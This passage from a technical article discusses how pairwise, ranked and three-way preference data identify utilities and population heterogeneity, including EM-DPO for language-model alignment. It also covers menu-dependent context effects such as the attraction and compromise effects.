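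Rankings help in every case. If people rank their top m options from each menu, the minimum number of answers in the 2018 paper falls by a factor of m, and the methods again come close to it. The Fisher information is consistent with this, since ranking the top three of ten equally good options gives as much information as 5.3 pairwise comparisons, almost three times as much as a single pick. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same pattern for the harder task of putting all n options in approximately the right order. Single picks from larger menus require about as many answers as pairs do, but ranking the top m reduces that number by a factor of m.

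Hajek and colleagues measure the amount of data by the total number of options shown across all people, rather than by the number of answers. They assume that each person ranks some of the n options under the Plackett–Luce model and that the utilities lie within a fixed range. Estimating the utilities reliably requires a total at least proportional to n, no matter how the researcher assigns the options. If the researcher assigns them at random, a total proportional to n log n is enough, whether people compare pairs or give long rankings, and even if the researcher splits the rankings into pairwise comparisons.

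The constant of proportionality still matters in practice. Hajek and colleagues simulated rankings of 1,024 options and cut them into shorter and shorter pieces. Going from full rankings to pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when the options were equally good and about sixfold when their utilities ranged from −2 to 2. The Fisher information predicts the fourfold increase, since each option contributes 0.25 to the trace in a pair and nearly 1 in a very long ranking.

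By this measure, picks from large menus do badly. A researcher who shows someone ten equally good laptops as five separate pairs gets five independent answers. Showing all ten together and asking for a ranking gives the equivalent of 14.1, but asking only for the best one gives 1.8. So if effort depends mainly on how many options a person has to examine, the researcher should ask for pairs or rankings. (All of this assumes that one set of utilities describes everybody; in a divided population, there are facts that no number of pairs can reveal.)

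### Time and mistakes

At equal accuracy, ranking four options is more efficient than comparing pairs if it takes less than 3.8 times as long as one comparison. Picking one option from four is more efficient only if it takes less than 1.5 times as long.

Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019), in *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, timed people as they ranked menus of different sizes, though by similarity rather than preference. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw a picture of one dish and ranked two to nine others by their similarity to it. Response times rose only modestly up to six dishes and much more steeply after that. If the same holds for preferences, rankings of up to six options teach a lot for the time they take, because a ranking of six equally good options teaches about as much as seven pairwise comparisons.

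In the main experiment, more than 7,000 workers answered 192,000 questions, ranking either two dishes or four. Canal and colleagues used the answers to build a map of 3,000 food pictures in which similar dishes lie close together, then tested how well the map predicted other people's comparisons. When an algorithm selected informative questions, ranking four dishes produced a better map than ranking two for the same total response time.

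People's rankings of four dishes also agreed better with the resulting map than their answers about two did (p = 0.007). Canal and colleagues suggest that more dishes make it clearer which kind of similarity matters. The way they screened workers could also explain the difference. They repeated one question in every batch of 25 and discarded the batch if the worker's two answers differed. Someone clicking at random has a one in two chance of repeating an answer about two dishes, but only a one in 24 chance of repeating a ranking of four. The check therefore removed careless workers more effectively from the group that ranked four.

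Accuracy matters a great deal, because information falls with the square of the noise. If the noise in people's utilities is 22% larger on a menu of four than on a pair, a pick from four gives no more information than a pairwise answer. That much extra noise would lower the rate at which people prefer the better of two options from 75% to 71%. The noise would have to almost double, lowering the 75% to 64%, before a ranking of four gave only as much information as one pairwise answer.

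*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a different way of getting more from each answer. Ten experts in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good behaviour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. Each expert used two tools for 21 minutes each, with half starting on one and half on the other. With the pairwise tool, the expert saw two video clips at a time and chose the better one. With the groupwise tool, the expert selected two groups of clips from a chart of all the clips, arranged by similarity, and said which group was better. The software turned each groupwise answer into as many pairs as there were clips in the larger group.

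| | Pairwise tool | Groupwise tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs recorded in 21 minutes | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Pairs that contradict the true goal | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The groupwise tool produced the better robot for seven of the ten experts, but with so few people, Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant. The experts found the groupwise tool more efficient but more demanding, though one thought the pairwise tool was more efficient because it offered only three possible answers.

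The 86.7% figure is based on pairs that the software generated, so it doesn't mean that the experts made decisions faster. The tools also differed in more than the number of clips, since only the groupwise tool let experts look through all the clips and choose what to compare. Nobody picked or ranked individual clips from a menu.

Simulations in the same paper separate some of these effects. Kompatscher and colleagues programmed artificial judges to make 400 comparisons in each of six tasks. When an algorithm selected the groups, the judges' answers yielded an average of 1,209 pairs, and the average reward was higher than with 400 ordinary pairs, though not significantly. When the researchers gave every method the same number of pairs, groups selected by the algorithm did significantly worse than ordinary pairs (p = 0.035), as expected if several pairs from one answer contain less information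 than the same number of separate answers. Groups that the judge selected to cover the whole range from bad to good behaviour did better than ordinary pairs, but not significantly (p = 0.078).

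## What three-way choices reveal about a divided population

Suppose a shop sells three laptops that differ only in screen size. The large one has a feature value of 1, the medium one 0 and the small one −1. Each customer has a weight for screen size, and a laptop's utility to that customer is the weight times the feature value. (This weight is different from an option's weight in Luce's formula.) Customers choose according to the multinomial logit model.

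In one possible population, every customer has a weight of 0 and is indifferent to screen size. In another, half have a weight of +2 and want a large screen, and half have a weight of −2 and want a small one. The shop can't tell these populations apart by asking each customer about one pair. Customers with a weight of +2 pick the large laptop over the medium one 88% of the time and those with −2 do so 12% of the time, which averages 50%, as in the indifferent population. The other pairs also split evenly in both, but the two populations choose differently when offered all three laptops.

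| Menu | Everyone indifferent | Half +2, half −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large, medium | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Medium, small | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Large, small | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Large, medium, small | 33%, 33%, 33% | 44%, 12%, 44% |

For a customer with a weight of +2, the exponentials of the three utilities are 7.39, 1 and 0.14. This customer picks the large laptop 86.7% of the time, the medium one 11.7% and the small one 1.6%. A customer with a weight of −2 has the same chances in reverse order. The medium laptop therefore gets 11.7% of the choices overall, and each of the others gets 44.1%.

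A customer picks the medium laptop from all three only if they prefer it to both of the others. In both populations, customers choose medium over large half the time and medium over small half the time. In the divided population, however, mostly different customers make these two choices, so few prefer medium to both. If about 30 customers each picked once from all three, the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the populations at the 5% significance level.

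Part of this inference holds without the logit model, as long as each customer picks according to some ranking. Anyone who would pick medium from {medium, small} but not from all three must rank the laptops large, medium, small. The share of customers with this ranking is therefore the share who pick medium from the pair minus the share who pick it from all three. This is 17% in the indifferent population and 38% in the divided one.

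But these rankings come from a single occasion, so the shop would have to ask the same customers again to show that the disagreement lasts. Saravanan and colleagues found the same for two-way answers.

### What single pairs can't show

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, generalise the example to people who compare responses from a language model. They assume that a response's reward to a person is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights vary between people. They prove that if each person answers one two-way question, even infinitely many people's answers don't determine how the weights are distributed. The proof uses the fact that for two people with exactly opposite weights, the chances of picking the first response add up to 1. If the two kinds of people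 are equally common, their choices split 50–50 on every pair of responses, however strong their preferences are.

Opposite weights also cancel when they aren't equally common. Suppose 60% of the laptop customers have a weight of +2 and 40% have a weight of −2. Choices between any two laptops then split exactly as they would if 20% had a weight of +2 and 80% were indifferent. In both cases, 57.6% pick large over medium. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) shows that the same thing happens without logit noise. Two-way choices reveal only how much more common each set of weights is than its exact opposite.

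This suggests one way to learn the distribution from single pairs. If the feature were price and nobody liked paying more, a researcher could rule out one of any two opposite weights, so the two could not cancel out. Gautier and Kitamura prove that two-way choices are then enough, provided the features vary without limit.

Knowing the number of groups can also help. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if there are two groups and each follows a Bradley–Terry model, pairwise choices determine the groups' utilities except in a set of special cases with measure zero. Utilities drawn at random would almost never fall in that set. The divided laptop population does, because its groups are exact opposites. Counting unknowns suggests that the method needs at least five options. With five, there are ten pairs and nine unknowns (four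 utilities for each group and the groups' relative size). With four, there are only six pairs for seven unknowns.

The subtitle of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, is therefore too strong as a general statement. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also says that rankings of three or more responses are necessary when people differ, without mentioning these exceptions.

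### Why a third option helps

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* that single picks from three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights, under conditions that Chidambaram and colleagues adopt. Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009) had given a proof in a working paper of the same title.

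The idea is to change one option slightly and see how its share responds. Write b for a person's weight and E for the average over people. Give two of three options a feature value of 0 and the third a small value a. The share who pick the third option is then approximately

1/3 + (2/9) E[b] a + (1/27) E[b²] a².

The slope reveals the average weight and the curvature reveals the average squared weight, which is 0 in the indifferent population and 4 in the divided one. Further terms reveal the averages of b³, b⁴ and so on, called the moments of the distribution. With only two options, the share is instead approximately

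1/2 + (1/4) E[b] a − (1/48) E[b³] a³.

The a² term and all other even powers are missing, so single pairs reveal the odd moments but not the even ones. Bajari and colleagues prove that with three or more options no term vanishes.

They also point out that pairwise choices are enough if people's weights on different features are statistically independent. Pairwise choices reveal both E[b₁b₂²] and E[b₁], and dividing the first by the second gives the missing E[b₂²]. This doesn't work if the average weight E[b₁] is zero, as it is in the divided laptop population.

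The theorem has four conditions.

- The moments must not grow too fast. This is Carleman's condition, and it ensures that only one distribution has those moments. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy it. The lognormal distribution, a common choice for weights on price, doesn't.
- The features must vary continuously and in every direction around zero, although the range can be tiny. Bajari and colleagues knew of no similar result for features that take only separate values, such as yes or no.
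- People's weights must be independent of the options they see. This could fail if people write their own prompts for a language model, because those who ask for poems may also want a different style.
- Each menu must contain at least three options.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the noise is logit. If the menu changes what people want, anyone using the method will mistake that change for a difference between people.

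The condition on features matters because a single menu can show that people disagree without showing how their preferences are distributed. In the laptop example, suppose 38% of customers have a weight of +3, 38% have a weight of −3, and 24% are indifferent. This population would choose each of the original three laptops almost exactly as often as the divided population does. But if the laptops had feature values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the middle one would get 21% of this population's picks, compared with 24% in the divided population.

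Without linear rewards, even picks from every possible menu may not be enough to recover a population's mixture of rankings. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) proves that some mixtures can't be recovered uniquely. For example, suppose half of a population ranks four options a, b, c, d and the other half ranks them b, a, d, c. A population split evenly between the rankings a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d would make the same picks from every menu. So you can't tell from the picks whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d.

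A developer may not need the whole distribution of weights. If rewards are linear and the aim is to find the response with the highest average reward, the average weights are enough. These averages are first moments, which are odd, so single pairs identify them under the theorem's other conditions. The third option is useful for learning how much people disagree and what groups they form.

### How much data this takes

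The theorem assumes unlimited data. It holds even if feature values vary only over a tiny range, but a small range makes learning very slow. If two laptops have a feature value of 0 and the third has 0.1, the third gets 33.48% of the divided population's picks, compared with 33.33% if everyone is indifferent. A shop would need about 800,000 picks from this menu to tell the two populations apart as reliably as it could with about 30 picks from the original menu.

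Weak disagreement is also hard to detect. With weights of ±0.5 instead of ±2, the medium laptop in the original menu gets 30.7% of picks, and the shop needs about 2,500 picks to detect the disagreement.

Escanciano (2020), in *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity*, proves a more general limit for the same model. Ten times as much data normally reduces the error of an estimate by about two thirds. Escanciano shows that no method can reliably achieve this when estimating the share of people with weights below a given level, unless it restricts the possible distributions of weights. This is because logit chances change smoothly with the weights, so people with similar weights make nearly the same choices.

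Escanciano tested this with simulated people from two equal groups, who each picked once from four options with two features. With 100 people, a standard estimator's figure for the share below a given level was off by about 19 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people, it was still off by 13 points. A version that limited how freely the estimate could vary had smaller errors, but they fell only from 10 points to 8.

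Assuming a few groups with known weights would restore the normal rate of improvement, at the risk of assuming the wrong groups.

### Sorting people into groups

Chidambaram and colleagues assume a limited number of groups, without assuming that the groups' preferences or members are known. They extend direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices. DPO measures the reward of a response by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, trains one copy of the model for each group.

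1. Start with several copies of the model and equal group sizes. The copies need different starting points, because identical copies would always receive the same training. A standard clustering method, k-means, provides the initial groups.
2. For each person, multiply each group's share of the population by the probability that its copy assigns to the person's answers. Dividing by the total over all groups gives the person's probability of belonging to each one.
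3. Set each group's share to the average of these probabilities. Retrain each copy on everyone's answers, giving more weight to people who probably belong to its group.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

In the divided laptop population, suppose one copy has learned a weight of +2 and the other −2. A customer who picks the large laptop from all three then has a 98% chance of belonging to the +2 group. A customer who picks large over medium from a pair has an 88% chance, so pairs are quite good for assigning people to groups that the algorithm has already found. Finding the groups from pairs is difficult, because if each customer compares only one pair, two indifferent copies fit the data as well as the correct ones.

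An experiment tested the method on simulated people, using 990 short phrases about behaviour, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. Two of the three simulated personalities had exactly opposite weights and made up 30% of the users each. The third made up 40%. Each user saw two or three phrases and picked one according to the logit model. The table shows how often the best copy for each personality agreed with that personality's choices.

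| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained with the true groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way picks | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two-way picks | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| K-means groups, three-way picks | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| K-means groups, two-way picks | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| One model for everyone (plain DPO) | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

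With EM-DPO, three-way picks gave higher accuracy for the two opposite personalities, while two-way picks gave higher accuracy for the third, for which plain DPO did better still. This makes sense because the opposite personalities' preferences cancel out in pairwise data, leaving only the third's. When the personalities are weighted by size, EM-DPO's accuracy was 60.4% with three-way picks and 58.0% with two-way picks. Plain DPO also scored 58.0%. The models trained with the true groups reached 74.4%, but they had much more data.

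Chidambaram and colleagues also measured how strongly the best copy favoured the phrases that users picked. By this measure, EM-DPO did better with three-way picks for all three personalities, but for the first personality, k-means groups with three-way picks scored higher than EM-DPO.

The results agree with the theory but are weak evidence for it. The paper's settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy figure comes from that many, its standard error is about three percentage points, and only the gain for the first personality is clearly larger than that. Some improvement would be likely even without hidden groups, because a pick from three options carries more information than a pick from two. The scoring also favours EM-DPO, because it counts only the best copy for each personality and EM-DPO had four copies to choose from, while k-means apparently had two and plain DPO had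 one.

The theorem also doesn't strictly apply, since the trait scores take only three values. Because the simulated users followed the logit model exactly, the experiment can't show whether three-way choices by real people would reveal their groups.

When a developer can release only one model, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the copies to limit the worst-off group's loss. In the personality experiment, that loss was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for plain DPO and 6.26 for choosing among the copies at random.

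### Asking the same person again

Another experiment in the same paper used only two-way picks, but collected 32 from each simulated user. The users represented Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and their answers followed real opinion polls. EM-DPO was more accurate than plain DPO for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. It favoured the users' chosen answers more strongly than plain DPO did for all four countries, so two-way picks can help separate groups when each person gives enough of them.

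In the laptop example, two answers from each customer are enough to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Each customer chooses between large and medium, then between medium and small. In the divided population, 79% will choose the larger screen both times or the smaller screen both times, compared with 50% in the indifferent population. About 20 customers answering both questions would distinguish the populations as reliably as about 30 customers choosing once from all three sizes.

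This works more generally. Chidambaram and colleagues' abstract says that two-way comparisons are insufficient when each person gives a finite amount of data, but their lemma covers only one answer per person. If each person answers about two varied pairs, their answers identify the whole distribution under the theorem's other conditions, provided that each person's two answers are independent given their weights. The answers taken singly reveal the odd moments. For small feature differences a and c, the two answers agree with probability of approximately

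1/2 + (1/8) E[b²] a c,

and the higher-order terms reveal the remaining even moments.

Learning one particular person's weights takes many more answers. Chidambaram and colleagues show that two-way comparisons are enough if the pairs vary in as many independent ways as there are features and the researcher knows the person's odds of choosing each option in every pair. They consider this impractical for language models, whose responses may differ in thousands of ways.

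A developer who can't assume linear rewards may need repeated answers even to find the response with the highest average reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that anonymous two-way answers aren't enough to identify it. In their example, three groups of equal size judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average reward |
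|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the other two, so DPO favours it. People offered all three would pick it only 22% of the time. Shirali and colleagues show that a second answer from each person helps to estimate how much rewards vary between people, which allows an approximate correction.

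*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many times each person must compare the same pair before the options can be ranked by average utility. The number grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference between two options' average utilities, and no method can improve on this rate. A simpler method estimates each person's utilities by maximum likelihood within the allowed range, then averages them. The number of comparisons it needs grows with 1/Δ², because averaging doesn't remove the bias in the individual estimates.

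One of the better methods corrects most of this bias using harmonic numbers. If an option wins W of a person's d comparisons, the method estimates the option's lead in utility as H_W − H_{d−W}, where H₀ = 0. When the true lead is 1, this estimate averages 0.93 after five comparisons and 0.99 after ten. Another method randomly varies how many comparisons it uses for each person. It occasionally uses many, but the average number stays constant however small Δ is.

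These methods need repeated, independent answers from each person, which developers seldom have. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user on average. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 paper, keeps ordinary two-way comparisons but combines them differently, because the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

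## When the menu changes what people choose

When customers differ, a shop that has asked only about pairs can wrongly predict what they will choose from a larger menu, even if each customer's utilities stay fixed. But sometimes the menu itself seems to change what people want. In one experiment, an elegant pen became more popular when a less attractive pen was also on offer. No mixture of customers with fixed utilities would behave this way.

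### Regularity

Picks satisfy regularity if adding an option never raises another option's chance of being picked. For any menu A, any option x in A and any new option z,

P(x | A ∪ {z}) ≤ P(x | A).

Every random utility model satisfies regularity. Anyone who picks x from the larger menu ranks x above everything else on it, so they would also pick x from the smaller one. The multinomial logit model is a random utility model, so it satisfies regularity.

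The reverse implications fail. If commuters treat a red bus and a blue bus as the same thing, their choices fit a random utility model but not the logit model. Regularity is also weaker than random utility. Suppose 40% of people pick x from {x, y}, 35% pick it from {x, y, z} and 35% pick it from {x, y, t}. If everyone follows a ranking, 5% of people rank x above y but below z, and 5% rank it above y but below t. At least 30% must therefore rank x first and pick it from all four options. Regularity alone would allow that share to be as low as zero. With only three options, regularity and random utility are equivalent.

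### Three context effects

Psychologists and marketing researchers have described three ways a new option can change the choice between existing ones. The table illustrates them with laptops, scored for speed and battery life.

| Effect | Original menu | Added laptop | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | (8, 2) and (2, 8) | (7.9, 2.1) | The similar laptop (8, 2) loses the most buyers |
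| Attraction | (8, 2) and (2, 8) | (7, 1) | (8, 2), which is better on both scores, gains buyers |
| Compromise | (8, 2) and (5, 5) | (2, 8) | (5, 5), now in the middle, gains on (8, 2) |

Amos Tversky studied the similarity effect in 1972, using choices among gambles and among college applicants. If buyers split evenly between the laptops (8, 2) and (2, 8), a near copy of (8, 2) might take half of that laptop's buyers and none from (2, 8), as with the buses. This violates IIA, but it satisfies regularity because neither original laptop gains buyers.

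Tversky's explanation was elimination by aspects. A person picks an attribute at random (important attributes are more likely to come up), discards the options that do badly on it, and repeats until one option is left. Half the buyers start with speed, discard (2, 8) and split between the two fast laptops. The other half start with battery life and take (2, 8). The attraction effect is harder to explain, as *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) notes. Elimination by aspects is a random utility model, so it can't produce that effect.

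Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which looks for the same effect in language models, describes their design. One group chooses between a target and a competitor. A second group chooses among the target, the competitor and a decoy, which is worse than the target in every respect but not worse than the competitor in every respect.

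Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. Simonson and Tversky published well-known examples of both effects in 1992, with a little over 100 people in each group.

| Option | Share on a menu of two | Share on a menu of three |
|---|---|---|
| $6 in cash | 64% | 52% |
| Elegant pen | 36% | 46% |
| Less attractive pen | – | 2% |
| | | |
| $170 camera | 50% | 22% |
| $240 camera | 50% | 57% |
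| $470 camera | – | 21% |

The elegant pen's gain violates regularity, so it is inconsistent with every random utility model. On its own it is weak evidence, because groups of this size would differ by 10 points or more about 13% of the time by chance. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) defines all three effects as reversals, in which the less popular of two options becomes the more popular. This is stricter than necessary, since an option can violate regularity without overtaking its rival. The pen, for example, remained less popular than the cash.

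The camera results are strong evidence against IIA but not against regularity. The middle camera's share rose by only 7 points, which could easily be chance, but its odds over the cheapest camera rose from even to about 2.6 to 1. Fixed rankings could explain the cheapest camera's fall from 50% to 22% only if at least 28% of people liked the most expensive camera best and the middle one least, which would be an odd ranking for someone weighing price against quality.

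The attraction and compromise effects can also appear in one person's fixed choices. *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices* (Freeman, 2016) describes someone who chooses x from {x, y} and from {x, z}, but y from {x, y, z}. This violates expansion consistency, because the person chooses x from both smaller menus but not from the menu that combines them. It also violates contraction consistency, because the person chooses y from the large menu but not from {x, y}.

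### The dispute over the attraction effect

In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that the attraction effect depends on how experimenters present the options. The effect generally appeared when attributes were given as numbers, as in most earlier studies, but generally disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported similar failures to find the effect that year. In 2021 Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett also found no effect in naturalistic choices without numerical descriptions.

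Huber, Payne and Puto replied to the 2014 papers, as did Simonson. They argued that the effect can occur only if people notice that the target is better than the decoy and don't already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor. In their view, many of the failed replications didn't meet these conditions. This is a reasonable defence of the original experiments, but it also means the effect may be uncommon outside them.

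The defence is also hard to test without independent evidence that people noticed the decoy was worse. One possible sign is that almost nobody picks it. In the lottery experiment of *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020), only one person in each of two groups, about 1.5%, took the dominated lottery, yet the decoy effect didn't appear. People may have recognised the decoy and ignored it, although some could have avoided it because they preferred the competitor. The paper suggests another explanation. The competitor had the largest top prize of the three lotteries, so the decoy may have drawn attention to that advantage instead of the target's.

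So describing options with numbers doesn't guarantee the attraction effect. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) also used lotteries, varied how much effort it took to consider them, and found statistical support for the effect only when the effort was intermediate. The experiments in which the effect has been strongest resemble a shop that lists laptops' speed and battery scores, not one where customers can try the laptops.

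### When it is reasonable to respond to the menu

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1990s that a sensible person's choices may depend on the menu. In one of his examples, a polite guest takes an apple when the plate holds two but turns down the same apple when it is the only one left, which violates contraction consistency.

In another example, an acquaintance invites someone in for tea, and the person prefers tea to going home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person goes home. They don't want the cocaine in either case, but they learn something about the acquaintance from the offer.

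The second apple changes what taking the first one means, since that apple is no longer the last one, whereas the offer of cocaine changes only what the visitor believes. The offer therefore shouldn't affect a visitor who already knew about the host's habits and had decided to stay.

Sen concluded more generally that choices, unlike statements, can't contradict each other on their own, so we can't call them inconsistent without knowing what the person is trying to achieve. By this standard, the compromise effect may be reasonable too, since a buyer who knows little about cameras might infer from a shop's range that the middle model suits most people. It is harder to justify choosing the elegant pen because a worse one is also on offer, although the worse pen might help a person see how good the elegant one is.

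As with the cake, a defender of contraction consistency can reply that "take the last apple" and "take an apple and leave one" are different options. But a defender could explain away any violation this way. If the description of every option includes the whole menu, no option ever appears on two menus, and contraction consistency rules out nothing.

Freeman proves a similar result for theories in which people judge options against a reference point, such as what they own or expect. Such a theory fits any choices if it doesn't restrict the reference points and researchers can't observe them. The proof assumes that a person with reference point x prefers x to everything else, and that the reference points on each menu are exactly the options the person chose from it.

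A more limited redescription can still make predictions. If the guest cares only about leaving an apple for someone else, they should behave the same way with three apples as with five. Theories of reference points also become testable once they say where the reference points come from. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people compare what they get with what they expected to get. Freeman gives an example with three lotteries:

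- p pays $1,000 for certain.
- q pays $2,900 or nothing, with equal chances.
- r pays nothing half the time, $2,000 a quarter of the time and $4,100 a quarter of the time.

The person values each option by adding its expected money to the expected gains and losses relative to what they expected, counting losses three times. If they expect to take p, they value p at 1,000, q at 900 and r at 1,050. They can therefore plan to take p when q is the only alternative. When r is also available, they know they would abandon p for r, so they can't believe a plan to take p. Planning to take q is better than planning to take r, so they take p from {p, q} but q from all three.

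This violates contraction consistency, but Freeman shows that the theory still implies expansion consistency, so a person who follows the theory cannot show the attraction effect or the compromise effect.

### Models of the menu's influence

In 2015, Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella designed a theory specifically for the attraction effect. Freeman explains that an option on the menu can act as a reference point. The person then considers only options at least as good as it on every criterion, and takes the one with the highest utility. If the decoy (7, 1) becomes the reference point, the person rules out (2, 8) because it is slower than the decoy, and takes (8, 2).

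*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) gives an explanation based on how options rank on each attribute. Between (8, 2) and (2, 8), each laptop ranks first on one attribute and second on the other. After (7, 1) joins them, (8, 2) ranks first for speed and second for battery life, while (2, 8) ranks third for speed and first for battery life. A buyer who added up the ranks would now put (8, 2) ahead, even while paying attention to the same attributes as before. In a related model in the same paper, though, picks satisfy regularity as long as the relevant attributes stay the same, so the attraction effect can occur only if the decoy changes them.

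Tversky and Simonson had suggested in 1993 that the menu changes how much weight a person gives to each attribute. Their approach needed a researcher to choose the attributes and specify how the weights change. Seshadri and colleagues instead learn the menu's influence from picks. In their context-dependent model, each option z pushes the utility of every other option x up or down by an amount u(x, z). The utility of x on menu A is the sum of these pushes,

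U(x | A) = Σ u(x, z),

over every z in A other than x. The chance of picking x is then

P(x | A) = exp(U(x | A)) / Σ exp(U(y | A)),

where the sum covers every y in A. If each option pushes all the others equally, this is the multinomial logit model.

With n options there are n(n − 1) pushes. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, so n(n − 1) − 1 are free. A low-rank version reduces this number by giving each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects others and one for how others affect it. The push u(x, z) is the sum of the products of matching entries, using one list from each option. This amounts to letting the menu change the weights on hidden attributes, as Tversky and Simonson proposed.

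| Model | Free parameters | With 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | n − 1 | 19 |
| Context-dependent, lists of two numbers | 4n − 4 | 76 |
| Context-dependent, all pushes separate | n(n − 1) − 1 | 379 |
| Any positive chances on every menu | (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 | 9,437,185 |

The context-dependent model includes the logit model as a special case, so comparing how well the two fit tests IIA. In simulations with six options, this test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as a 5% test should. A test based on the unrestricted model in the last row wrongly rejected IIA far too often unless there was a lot of data.

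Seshadri and colleagues applied the model to two surveys of travel around San Francisco, covering 5,029 journeys to work and 3,157 shopping trips. The test strongly rejected IIA (p = 10⁻⁷). They also fitted several models to 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. Both the low-rank version and the version with separate pushes predicted better than the logit model and mixtures of logit models, and the low-rank version did so whatever the length of its lists. The version with separate pushes gave the traveller's actual choice a typical probability of about 45% for work and 21% for shopping, and the low-rank version predicted better still.

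These results show that the extra parameters improve prediction, but not that menus change what individual travellers want. The menus were not randomly assigned, so people who could cycle to work may differ in other ways from people who couldn't. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) explains that mixed logit, which gives different people different fixed preferences, can also violate IIA in aggregate data. Outperforming a few such mixtures makes it less likely that differences between people explain the results, but doesn't rule it out.

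In a third dataset, people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The menu matters here because a beach is the odd one out beside two mountains but not beside another beach and a mountain. The low-rank model again predicted best, and in the fitted model, similar photographs make each other less likely to be picked.

Seshadri and colleagues' model needs data on every option it covers, so it can't predict choices that involve a newly released laptop. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes two neural network designs that take the options' features as input and return the whole set of chosen options.

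- First evaluate, then aggregate: one network scores each option alone, and another scores it against each rival. The option's utility is its own score plus the average of its scores against the rivals.
- First aggregate, then evaluate: one network turns each option into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the menu. Another network then scores each option together with this average.

The person chooses every option whose utility exceeds a threshold. Unlike an ordinary threshold rule, this allows the same laptop to be chosen from one menu but not from another. The first design resembles the context-dependent model, since each rival contributes separately. The second can take the whole menu into account, for example by favouring options close to its average.

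### Why pairs are not enough

A context effect is a difference in how people choose from different menus, so we can't establish one by observing only one kind of menu. Suppose a buyer always takes the laptop closest to the menu's average. When the menu has only two laptops, both are equally close to the average, so the buyer always seems indifferent. When the menu is (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8), the same buyer always takes the compromise, (5, 5).

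In the context-dependent model, only the difference between two options' effects on each other matters when they are offered as a pair. Raising both effects by the same amount changes no prediction about pairs, even if that amount varies from pair to pair. Seshadri and colleagues prove more generally that choices from menus that are all the same size, whether two or larger, never determine these effects.

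In this example, e = (8, 2), f = (2, 8), the decoy is g = (7, 1), and every push is zero except those between e and g. In each row of the table, buyers split evenly between e and f, and also between f and g, while 98% pick e over g.

| Push of g on e | Push of e on g | Pick e from all three | Pick f | Pick g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | −3 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 0 | −4 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
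| −1 | −5 | 27% | 73% | 0.5% |

The decoy strongly helps e in the first row and harms it in the last. When all the menus have the same size, Seshadri and colleagues add a penalty on large parameters, which makes the software return a single solution. Here it would return the first row and predict a large attraction effect, although the other rows fit the data equally well.

Even if picks satisfy regularity, pairs can hide which option a person considers best. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, model a person who sometimes thinks carefully and sometimes chooses on impulse. With probability α, the person takes the best option on the menu. Otherwise they pick by Luce's formula, with weights that may reflect how noticeable the options are:

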